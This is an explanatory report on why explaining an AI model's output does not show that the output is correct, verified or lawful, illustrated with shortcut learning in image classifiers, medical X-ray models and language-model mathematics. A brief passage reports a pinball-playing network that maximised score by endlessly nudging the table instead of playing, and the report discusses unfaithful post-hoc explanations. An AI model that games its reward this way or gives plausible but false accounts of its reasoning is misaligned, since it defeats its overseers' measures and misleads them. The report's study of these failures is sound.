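# Explainability, verifiability and accuracy: why understanding a model's output does not show that it is correct or compliant

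## Four questions about a model's output

An AI system is explainable if people can learn how or why it produced an output. The most capable machine-learning systems compute their outputs from millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons, and the field of explainable AI (XAI) developed to explain those outputs. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, date the field's formal start to a 2016 programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In the same year the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and explanation became a legal concern as well as a technical one.

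An explanation is a claim about the system that produced the output. Whether the output is true is a separate question, as are whether the system meets a stated requirement and whether its owner may lawfully use it. These are easy to confuse. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), begins with the story of one author's father, who had cancer. He trusted his treatment because his oncologist explained it in terms he could follow. His trust may well have been deserved, but the explanation would not make the treatment work.

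### A refused loan

A lender scores each applicant by subtracting her debt from her yearly income, both in thousands, and approves her if the score is at least 20. One applicant earns 45 and her file shows a debt of 30, so she scores 15 and the lender refuses her. But a clerk mistyped the debt. She owes 3, which would have given her a score of 42.

Anybody can repeat the rule's computation on paper and see why it came out as it did. One can also prove that more income never turns an approval into a refusal. If an applicant with debt *d* has an income that rises from *a* to *b*, the score rises from *a* − *d* to *b* − *d*, so a score that had reached 20 still reaches it. Suppose the lender also reviewed its past decisions and found 92% of them right, meaning that it had lent to people able to repay and turned away people who were not. (This is hard to establish, because the people it turned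 away never had the chance to repay.) This refusal is still wrong, even if the rule can be understood, has this proven property and gave the right decision in 92% of past cases.

Four different claims about the system and its output are at issue here, and each compares something different.

| Claim | What it compares | Evidence it needs | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained | An account of how the output arose, with the model's actual computation | The computation itself, if people can read it; otherwise tests of whether the account predicts the model's behaviour | Yes: 45 − 30 = 15, which is below 20 |
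| Accurate | Outputs, with the truth | An independent source of the truth, for the single case or for a representative set of cases | 92% of past decisions were right; this one is wrong |
| Verified | The system or an output, with a specification | A written specification, and a proof or check that the system or output meets it | Yes, for "more income never turns an approval into a refusal" |
| Compliant | The system, its provider and its user, with their legal duties | Whatever the applicable law requires them to do and to document | Open: it depends on the lender's duties about records, reasons and corrections |

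A "yes" in one row does not answer the questions in the other rows, and neither does a "no". If an unreadable neural network had approved this applicant, the approval would still have been right. When a program returns 101 and 103 as the factors of 10,403, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying, without knowing how the program found it.

The first two rows remain separate questions even when an explanation can be proved true. As Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) write in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, "A model can be inherently explainable but wrong". They require an explanation to include both a hypothesis about what some component of a model does and evidence that the component does it. One of their examples is a component that computes β₁(age − 50)² + β₀ as a contribution to a risk score. With β₁ positive, the first derivative is zero at age 50 and the second is positive, which proves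 the explanation that the component yields a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at 50. The proof does not show whether people of 50 are really at the lowest risk, because that depends on facts about people, not on the model's formula.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

So far the explanation of the refusal has been true, but explanations can also be false, and a false one may sound better than a true one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing.

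An explanation can easily be plausible and false. Suppose the lender's letter in the loan case says, "We refuse applicants whose debt exceeds half their income." This fits the decision, since the applicant's debt of 30 is two-thirds of her income of 45, and many applicants would think it a more sensible policy than the real one. But it is false, because somebody with an income of 100 and a debt of 60 would fail the policy in the letter and pass the lender's actual rule with a score of 40. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that infinitely many explanations fit any decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through one data point, while only one matches the process that produced it. They add that the person who receives an explanation may have no way to tell which sort it is. The applicant can't tell from her letter; she would need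 to see how the lender treats other people.

The risk is greatest with a *post-hoc explanation*, which is computed after the fact for a model that people cannot read directly. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems in which a separate text generator, trained on human-written explanations, produces a justification for each prediction. This training rewards text that sounds right, and nothing in it ties the text to the prediction model. There is a related doubt about a language model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step text it writes before its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an "open validation problem", because researchers can assess it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

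An explanation can help its users without being faithful, that is, without accurately describing what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment. Imagine a system that explains each output with a heat map over the words of the input. This is a kind of *feature attribution*, an explanation that gives every part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. When the output is correct, the system highlights random content words, and when it is wrong, random punctuation marks. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and make better decisions, even though every map gives a false account of what the model did. The same reasoning leads Jacovi and Goldberg to exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness, because people who could judge it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

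In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful account of the reasons, and acts on reasons that played no part in the prediction. A faithful account would show the judge what the model had relied on, which is worth knowing, but not whether the defendant will reoffend.

A faithful explanation can even mislead people because it is accurate about the model. A *counterfactual explanation* states what change to the input would have changed the output. For the refused applicant, the explanation is that the lender would have approved the loan if her recorded debt had been 25 or less. This is true of the rule, but if she took it as advice, she would try to pay off 5 when she owes only 3.

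### One output and the average

An output is *correct* if it matches the truth. *Accuracy* is the share of outputs that are correct on a stated set of cases, and the figure means little without the set. Afroogh and colleagues stress that accuracy measures how often predictions are correct, not how or why the model makes them. A model can therefore score highly with the help of a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right answer in the available data but is not what the task is about.

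An average also doesn't show where the errors fall. Suppose a lender decided 920 of 1,000 past loan applications correctly, and that 900 of the files were clean and 100 contained a typing mistake. The lender could have been right on 873 of the clean files (97%) and only 47 of the faulty ones (47%). For an applicant whose file is faulty, the relevant figure is then 47%, not the overall 92%. The 80 errors could all be refusals of people who would have repaid, or all loans to people who defaulted, and the average would still be 92%. That figure would also stop describing the lender's decisions after a *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases on which its staff tested the rule and those that now come in, for instance because a new clerk makes more typing mistakes.

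Uncertainty also raises the question of what counts as a correct decision, since a lender who grants a loan at good odds may still lose the money. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates the decision a model makes from the "epistemically correct" one, which follows from the real probability of the outcome. In one of its constructed examples, the threshold for a positive decision is 0.5 and a case has a real probability of 0.49. The correct decision is negative, so the model's positive decision is an error however the case turns out. Lenders do not know the real probabilities, so in practice they mostly have to judge decisions by their outcomes over many cases.

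### Verification and validation

A *specification* is a precise statement of a property that a system or an output must have. *Verification* means showing that the system or output meets it. A *certificate* is evidence of this that others can check without trusting whoever produced it. The short argument about rising incomes is a certificate because a sceptic can check it line by line without trusting the lender.

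Verification can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. Suppose the lender specified that its program must approve an application exactly when *recorded* income minus *recorded* debt is at least 20. The program met this specification even in the wrongful refusal. The failure was in *validation*, the engineers' term for showing that a system does what its users need in the conditions of use, which includes checking whether the specification is right. This one was wrong, or at least incomplete, because it did not require the records to be true. Further proof that the program subtracts correctly would not have exposed the problem, but comparing a sample of files with the applicants' own bank statements might have.

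The loan rule also lacks *robustness*, which in proofs about neural networks means that small changes to an input do not change the output. At the threshold, the rule approves an applicant with a score of 20 but refuses one with 19.9. Any rule with a sharp cut-off has this problem near the cut-off, which is why proofs of robustness cover particular inputs and a stated size of change.

*Compliance* means that the system, its provider and its user meet the legal requirements that apply to them, and it is a separate claim from the other three. Phillips and colleagues cite the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and Article 13 of the GDPR as laws that require a decision to come with information about the reasoning behind it. A lender might satisfy such a duty with a letter that truthfully explains a mistaken refusal. A refusal can also be right about an applicant's finances but unlawful because the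 lender used her ethnicity to reach it.

### How NIST draws the lines

The two NIST documents that deal with these terms distinguish explanation from accuracy. Phillips and colleagues propose four principles for systems that are meant to be explainable. "Explanation" requires the system to supply reasons or evidence for its outputs, and "meaningful" requires that the intended audience understand them. "Explanation accuracy" requires that the reasons correctly reflect how the system produced the output. "Knowledge limits" requires the system to operate only in the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough. For example, a bird-species classifier given a photograph of an apple should report that it found no bird.

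Phillips and colleagues call explanation accuracy "a distinct concept from decision accuracy", which is whether the system's judgement is right. In their terms, the lender's account of the refusal has full explanation accuracy, even though the refusal was the wrong decision. They also note that in 2021 researchers had standard measures for decision accuracy but were still developing them for explanation accuracy. Even a good measure would have to allow for the audience. Their example is the US weather service's alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which everyone understands but which omits the reason for the warning. A fuller explanation would be more accurate but less useful to people who need to act before the tornado arrives.

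NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, treats accuracy and explainability separately. Its chapter on *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* places accuracy under "valid and reliable", which it treats as the base for the other characteristics, and has another entry for "explainable and interpretable". The chapter notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system has these qualities. This is a fair reason to want explanations. It matters most where nobody can check the outputs directly, and rather little for the two factors of 10,403, which can be checked by multiplying them.

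NIST is revising the framework. The change it reports from the White House's July 2025 plan is the removal of references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, which does not affect these distinctions. The vocabulary of testing is less settled. Following an international standard, the chapter defines validation as confirmation by objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use, but it does not define verification. In a later draft on a testing scheme called a TEVV-Athlon, NIST asks readers to comment on how to define both words. Afroogh and colleagues use "verification" for tests in which domain experts compare predictions with established knowledge and real-world outcomes. In the engineers' usage, such tests are closer to measuring accuracy or to validation.

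### "Explainable" and "interpretable"

Researchers use "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently. Jacovi and Goldberg treat them as synonyms and list many other terms used for faithfulness, including "fidelity", "transparency" and "trustworthiness". Sheh and Monteath point out that some authors call faithfulness "accuracy", which invites the confusion that the NIST report is meant to prevent. In NIST's framework, explainability covers *how* a system made a decision, and interpretability covers *why* it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. Afroogh and colleagues reserve "interpretable" for glass-box models, whose inner workings developers and domain experts can understand directly, and use "explainable AI" for attempts to account for other models. Merry and colleagues also distinguish an *explainable* model, for which a verified account could exist, from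 an *explained* one, for which somebody has produced that account.

The rest of this report uses these terms much as Afroogh and colleagues do. An *interpretable model* is simple enough for people to follow its actual computation, as with the lender's subtraction. An *explanation* is any account, faithful or not, of how or why a system produced an output, whether someone read it off an interpretable model or computed it post hoc. The type of model does not by itself determine whether people can follow its computation. Most textbooks count a regression formula as interpretable, but Merry and colleagues argue that a large one may fail their test for explainability while a sparse neural network could pass it. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim to test.

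## Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can achieve high accuracy by relying on a shortcut. People call such a model "right for the wrong reasons", but they use the phrase for three different faults, all of which can occur in a model with an excellent test score. The model may rely on a cue that works where developers collected their data but fails elsewhere. It may rely on a real correlation that is dangerous to act on. Or it may give an invalid argument for a true conclusion.

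### How training produces shortcuts

Developers train most models by minimising average error. Given *N* examples, each with an input *x* and a label *y*, the training procedure adjusts the model *f* to make

(1/*N*) × Σ loss(*f*(*x*), *y*)

as small as possible, where the loss measures how far a prediction is from its label. The formula contains predictions and labels, but nothing about how the model should get from one to the other, so any cue that helps to predict the label lowers the loss. The example in Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, is a model that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. It receives pictures and labels, with no statement of what makes a bird a waterbird. Since most waterbirds appear in front of water, the model can do well by classifying the background.

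Suppose hospital staff put a small marker on some chest X-rays, and in 95% of the images the marker matches the disease, meaning that either the image has a marker and the patient is ill, or it has no marker and the patient is healthy. A classifier that reads only the marker is right 95% of the time. If its developers set aside a random fifth of the hospital's images for testing, the marker will match the disease in about 95% of those too, so the classifier will score about 95% on the test.

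At a second hospital, half the patients are ill and the marker is unrelated to the disease. If a share *q* of the images carry the marker, the classifier is right about half of those (the patients who are ill) and half of the rest (the patients who are healthy). Its accuracy is *q* × ½ + (1 − *q*) × ½ = ½ for any *q*, which is no better than chance. The failure is harder to see when the disease is rarer. If 10% of patients are ill and an unrelated 10% of images carry the marker, the accuracy is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, but the classifier finds only 10% of the ill patients.

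Training may not favour real signs of disease, even where they exist. Suppose that a sign in the lungs agrees with the disease in 90% of images at both hospitals, that half the patients at the first hospital are ill, and that the marker and the sign err independently. When an image has the marker but not the sign, the odds that the patient is ill are 0.95 × 0.10 to 0.05 × 0.90, or about two to one. When it has only the sign, the odds are about two to one that the patient is well. The most accurate rule at the first hospital is therefore to follow the marker whenever the two disagree, which means ignoring the lungs. A classifier that relied on the lungs would score 90% at both hospitals, but a test at the first would rank it below the classifier that follows the marker, which scores 95% there and 50% at the second.

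This fits Steinmann and colleagues' explanation that models tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. They also mention a bias towards whatever is simplest to learn. Very large models are even more susceptible, because they can memorise the exceptions, such as the 5% of images in which the marker is wrong, instead of learning the real signs.

A model with this fault scores well on the test set, unlike one that is *overfitting*, which learns peculiarities of its training examples and then does badly on the test set. *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes* makes this distinction about programs that predict which mutations drive cancer. A confounder in both the training and the test data raises both scores, even if the model has failed to capture the biology the researchers wanted to study, and carefully separating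 the training examples from the test examples doesn't remove it.

Steinmann and colleagues call a correlation *spurious* if it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to the task as people intend it. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, like the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from how people gathered the data, for instance if one photographer took all the waterbird pictures and signed them. If the task were instead to recognise habitats, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. People therefore can't tell from the data alone whether a model's reason is wrong, because that depends on what they want the model for.

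### The horse and the copyright tag

Researchers often call this fault the *Clever Hans effect*, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early 20th century. Hans was responding to involuntary cues from the people around him, and he could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face. *The Clever Hans Mirage* by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a survey of the machine-learning research, describes modern models as "no different". It gives backgrounds, textures and secondary objects as examples of spurious features, whose correlation with the label tends to change when the data change.

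Psychologists have known about such cues for a century and still overlook them. In *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, Beran (2012) criticizes animal studies in which the same experimenter sets up the choices, presents them, watches the animal respond and records the result. The animal may have solved the problem or picked up cues from the experimenter, and its score is consistent with either explanation. The remedy is to break the link between the cue and the answer without changing the problem, for example by using an experimenter who does not know the answer. The most convincing studies of machine-learning models use a similar method.

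*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small patches of an image. Both had excellent test accuracy on categories such as "horse". The researchers used a feature-attribution method that divides a model's output score among the pixels of the image. In one horse picture, the neural network's score came mainly from the horse and its rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's score came mainly from the lower left corner, which held a copyright tag.

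About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the benchmark's pictures came from an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, and neither organisers nor participants noticed the tags for many years. The same Fisher-vector method recognised boats by the water and trains by the rails. Boats also appear with water, and trains with rails, outside the collection, but horses and copyright tags were correlated only within it.

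An attribution map may be wrong about how the model works, so Lapuschkin and colleagues tested theirs by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher-vector classifier's output for "horse" weakened considerably, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

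Besides the tag, the older classifier used horses with riders and the wooden hurdles of show-jumping courses as cues, which the researchers found by grouping its attribution maps for all the horse pictures. The neural network used a shortcut for aeroplanes. It accepts only square pictures, so software fills in the edges of the others, and for aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, continued from the sky. The network had learned to use these borders to recognise aeroplanes, and its output changed a good deal when the researchers filled the edges in another way. They had missed this shortcut when they looked through the attribution maps by hand.

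Another of their cases involves no misleading data. A neural network that learned to play a pinball video game outscored human players without using the flippers. It moved the ball to a high-scoring switch, then nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. A physical machine would shut down after a few strong shoves. The score was genuine, but a high score was a poor specification of playing pinball well, so this is a failure of validation, like the lender's use of unchecked records.

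### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020 several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of other patients from another, so any systematic difference between the two sources predicts the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models the same way to find out what such models learn. Their 408 positive images came from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and other online sources, and their negative images came from a set of more than 112,000 X-rays taken at one US hospital.

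The models did well on new images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers also trained models on the Spanish images, expecting them to learn fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from the same region. These models also did well on their own test set and badly on the other data.

A drop like this doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut. The researchers checked whether the neural networks were too complex, but simpler models did no better. They also considered whether the task had changed. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients may have had nothing visible in their lungs, while images that authors choose for publication are more likely to show the disease. But the gap remained when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had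 noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

More direct evidence came from an experiment with the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left or right, which differed in style between the two sources. In one pair of images, the researchers swapped the letters of an infected and an uninfected patient. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell about 280-fold for the infected one. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four of these changed the output more than the letters did. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds, since patients' positions differed between the sources.

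The models probably used some real signs of disease too, because the attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues conclude, however, that these signs explain only a minority of the performance. Half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals, and some of what remained may also have come from shortcuts. Neural networks can tell from an X-ray what sex the patient is and whether the beam passed from front to back or back to front, even at new hospitals. If more men than women are infected at both the old hospital and the new one, a model can improve its results at both by recognising men. A good result at a new hospital is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the old hospital's cues are absent there. In the marker example, the classifier would again have scored 95% at a second hospital whose staff used markers in the same way.

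*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes a shortcut that can be common to many hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on later X-rays. A model that learns to spot the drain is of little use, because it finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. In experiments on two large public collections of X-rays, performance fell when the researchers excluded images with drains. The overall figure had included these already diagnosed patients along with those who most needed a diagnosis.

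Better data can remove particular cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a test of four COVID-19 image collections using "detective" models that each use one cue, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate positive from negative images better than chance, the collection contains that shortcut. The test found shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open collection that computer scientists assembled, and neither in three collections that medical professionals assembled. A clean result covers only the cues for which someone has built a detective.

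### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

The shortcuts described so far arose when a model learned one task from labelled examples. Many developers now start from a *foundation model*, which has learned general-purpose descriptions of images or text from a very large collection without task-specific labels. They then train a small classifier on top of it. If the foundation model's descriptions depend on irrelevant features, every classifier that uses them may depend on those features too.

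Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for this in several such models. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a medical model trained to match images with their captions. Their X-rays came from the same two kinds of source as in DeGrave and colleagues' first experiment. The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, with infected and uninfected patients weighted equally. It made no mistakes on images from the US hospital, which were all negative. On images from the public collection, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the uninfected patients. The test set included only 25 of these patients, so the 40% is a rough estimate based on ten misclassified images.

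The researchers then examined why PubMedCLIP treated two images as similar, using an attribution method that divides the similarity score among pairs of regions in the two images. For pairs of X-rays from infected patients, much of the similarity came from writing on the images. They found the same sensitivity to text in CLIP, the general-purpose model from which PubMedCLIP derives. A classifier built on CLIP identified types of truck with 85.0% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 80.5% when the researchers inserted a logo into every image. After they removed the internal components of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy on the images with logos returned to 85.0%, which supports the view that text caused the drop.

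A loss of 4.5 percentage points is far smaller than the fall from 95% to 50% in the marker example, because CLIP also uses features of the trucks themselves. In practice, most models with shortcuts probably depend only partly on the wrong cue, which lowers their accuracy by a few points on average and by more in particular groups of cases. Two other image models in the study, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, showed no such effect with the logo, but they responded to people in pictures of fish rather than to the fish. When the researchers kept only pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for the classifier built on SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for the one built on Barlow Twins.

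Kauffmann and colleagues trace these differences to the training methods as much as to the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with text, so text that appears in a picture helps it. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise two cropped versions of one picture as the same, and a person in the middle tends to remain in both versions.

The largest loss of performance in the study followed an improvement in the data. A simple model inspects photographs of manufactured goods by measuring how far each differs, pixel by pixel, from photographs of faultless items. It missed 4% of the defective items in the original test, but 26% after the researchers switched to better software for shrinking the photographs, which smooths the transitions between pixels. The model had relied partly on fine-grained noise that the better software removes, and no test that used only the old software could have shown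 this.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

The best-known medical case of a wrong reason differs from these because the correlation was real and would probably have held in a test at another hospital. In the mid-1990s a large US project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted and low-risk patients treated at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying than others.

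This was a real pattern in the data. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients die in intensive care, that 20% would die if they were sent home, and that 11% of other patients die. A model that predicts a risk of 5% for asthmatics and 11% for others is accurate for both groups, and will be accurate for new patients as long as doctors treat them in the same way. But if the hospital uses these predictions to decide who gets a bed and sends asthmatics home, 20% of them will die, because they no longer get the care that kept their risk low.

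The neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. The team compared models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. On one dataset the neural networks reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the patient's features. On another their lead was only about 0.02. The project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the asthma problem itself was fixable. The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and could have retrained them without asthmatics or without the asthma feature. It was worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received more aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might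 have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer type of interpretable model on one of the old datasets, with 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. The model is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features:

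*g*(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *g* is a fixed function that puts the outcome on a suitable scale. Anyone can plot each curve *f*ⱼ to see how a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which is much harder to read. Like the models of the 1990s, it predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect the same cause, since these patients may receive care earlier and more of it.

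The researchers could delete the asthma term or redraw it, but either change would probably lower the measured accuracy a little. The asthmatics in the test set had also been in intensive care, so a model scores better if it predicts that they will survive. Caruana (2022), in slides for a talk, notes that learning such patterns raises a model's test accuracy and that whether a model is correct depends on its use. In his view, the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. The insurer wants to know how patients will fare under their usual care, while a doctor choosing that care needs to know what would happen without it.

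More data of the same sort would not have helped. Learning what happens to asthmatics who stay at home would require withholding care from them, which is usually unethical. The team recognised the problem because they knew how hospitals treat asthma, which was not in the dataset.

### Medical questions answered without the image

The problem of cues recurs in large language models, in a form that is unusually easy to test. A *vision-language model* takes an image and a question and returns a text answer. If the question needs the image, one can remove the image and check whether the model still answers correctly.

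*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) applied this test to 175 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark based on the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Clinicians had agreed that each question required the image, and the researchers had checked that the wording did not give the answer away. Random guessing would get 20% right, but most of the models scored well above that without the image. They may have relied on how often certain answers are correct or appear with certain words, or the questions may have been in their training data, since many are publicly available. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, had the lowest score, 3.4% (6 of the 175), because it frequently refused to answer, which is what most people would want a medical system to do when the image is missing.

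Models differ in how much their answers depend on the image. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) reports on 60 Italian questions that required an image to answer. When the researchers replaced the image with a blank one, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27.9 percentage points, while three other models lost less than 10, one of them only 2.4. Each of the 60 questions is worth about 1.7 points, so the smaller losses are hard to distinguish from no loss. The image made almost no difference to the score of the model that lost 2.4 points, although that score was supposed to measure how well the model reads images.

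A comparison of two averages can also hide what happens to individual questions. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly with images and 650 without them. The images may have helped with 50 questions and harmed none, or helped with 200 and caused errors on 150. To separate these possibilities, *JMed48k* (2026) asks each of 2,579 questions from Japanese licensing examinations for the health professions twice, with and without its image. It sorts the results into four groups: correct both times, correct only with the image, correct only without it, and wrong both times. The net effect of the images is the second group's share minus the third's.

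A model that answers correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one, because the wording and the image may each be enough to answer the question. A stricter test is to keep the question and change the image so that the right answer changes too. A model that uses the image should then change its answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) combines such swaps with several controls. The eight openly available systems it examines include two language models that receive only the question, which show how well a model can do from the wording alone, and a simple classifier that receives only the image, which shows how much can be predicted without any text. The use of the image varied from one medical finding to another, and the researchers conclude that accuracy on such a benchmark does not establish that a model uses the X-ray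 at all.

Another approach is to design the test so that the wording alone does not reveal the answer. *Medical-Checklist* (2026) gives a model one image and two captions, and the model must choose the correct caption. Four leading medical models that had done very well on ordinary medical questions about images had trouble with this, and the researchers doubt that the models correctly understand what the images show. The test is weaker if an incorrect caption would be implausible for any patient, because a model could then rule it out without looking at the image.

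### Correct answers from invalid arguments

Someone who simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the step is invalid. Applied to 36/63, it gives 3/3, or 1, instead of 4/7. Reading the step is enough to see that it is invalid even for 16/64, without any change of hospital or camera.

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models reach correct answers to competition mathematics problems through unsound reasoning. They collected solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the preliminary round of the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad and the public dataset OpenMathReasoning. Of these problems, 146 required an answer rather than a proof. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience read each solution alongside the official one, and three of them in turn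 reviewed every judgement. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it.

| Source of problems | Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

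The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly, but their reasoning was sound for only 39.7% of the problems. About half of the correct answers therefore came from flawed reasoning, including all 13 correct answers to the IMO problems. The paper's introduction gives 57.7% as the share of sampled OpenMathReasoning solutions that contain flaws, but in the results 57.7% is the share of correct answers with sound reasoning, which matches the 30 out of 52 in the table.

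One fault the graders looked for was guessing, which meant stating a general result after only trying a few cases or spotting a pattern. Suppose a problem asks for the largest value of *xy* when *x* + *y* = 10. Trying *x* = *y* = 5 gives 25, which is the right answer, but this doesn't rule out any other pair. (The proof takes one more line. If *x* = 5 + *t* and *y* = 5 − *t*, then *xy* = 25 − *t*², which is never more than 25.) Like the shortcuts in images, such guesses succeed more often here than they would elsewhere, because competition problems often have neat, symmetrical answers.

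How developers train these models helps explain the result. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) points out that training a language model to solve problems mainly rewards a correct final answer rather than a correct chain of thought, so a model that guesses 25 gets the same reward as one that proves it. The researchers instead start the model off with a chain of thought that contains a deliberate mistake, in either the calculation or the reasoning, and train it to recover.

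The low share of sound solutions also reflects a strict standard, under which one bad step fails the whole solution. If a solution has 30 steps and each has an independent 97% chance of being sound, the whole solution has only about a 40% chance of being sound. Many of the flawed solutions may have been nearly valid. The study also covers only two models from early 2025, so its percentages don't describe later systems.

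How much an invalid derivation matters depends on what the reader wants from it. Someone who needs only the final number, and can check it, loses little. A student learning the method, or an engineer who wants to apply the same steps to another problem, may be badly misled. A proof has no final answer that can be checked separately, so a flawed proof does not establish the theorem, even if the theorem is true.

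Reading the steps is slow for people, and other language models are only moderately good at it. Guo and colleagues asked several models to identify the flawed solutions and scored them by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the flawed solutions and raises few false alarms. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 75.9% when it judged a whole solution at once and 83.4% when it judged the steps one by one. Both the human graders and these models assess the written argument, which may not be how the model that wrote it reached its answer.

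## Whether an explanation is true of the model

Lapuschkin and colleagues could check their attribution maps by editing the pictures, but most people who receive an explanation have no similar way to test it. How far they can rely on the explanation depends on how it was computed. The common methods all reduce a complicated model to one number per feature.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs only the ability to run the model. To explain how a classifier labelled a message, the software makes thousands of copies with random words removed and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model *g*, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words present, by minimising

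Σ *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

over the copies *z*. Here *f*(*z*) is the classifier's output, and *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/*σ*²) makes a copy count for less the greater its distance *D* from the original message. The constant *σ* sets how quickly the influence fades. The user limits the number of words, and the explanation consists of those words and their weights. For images, the software greys out patches of similar pixels instead of removing words.

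LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

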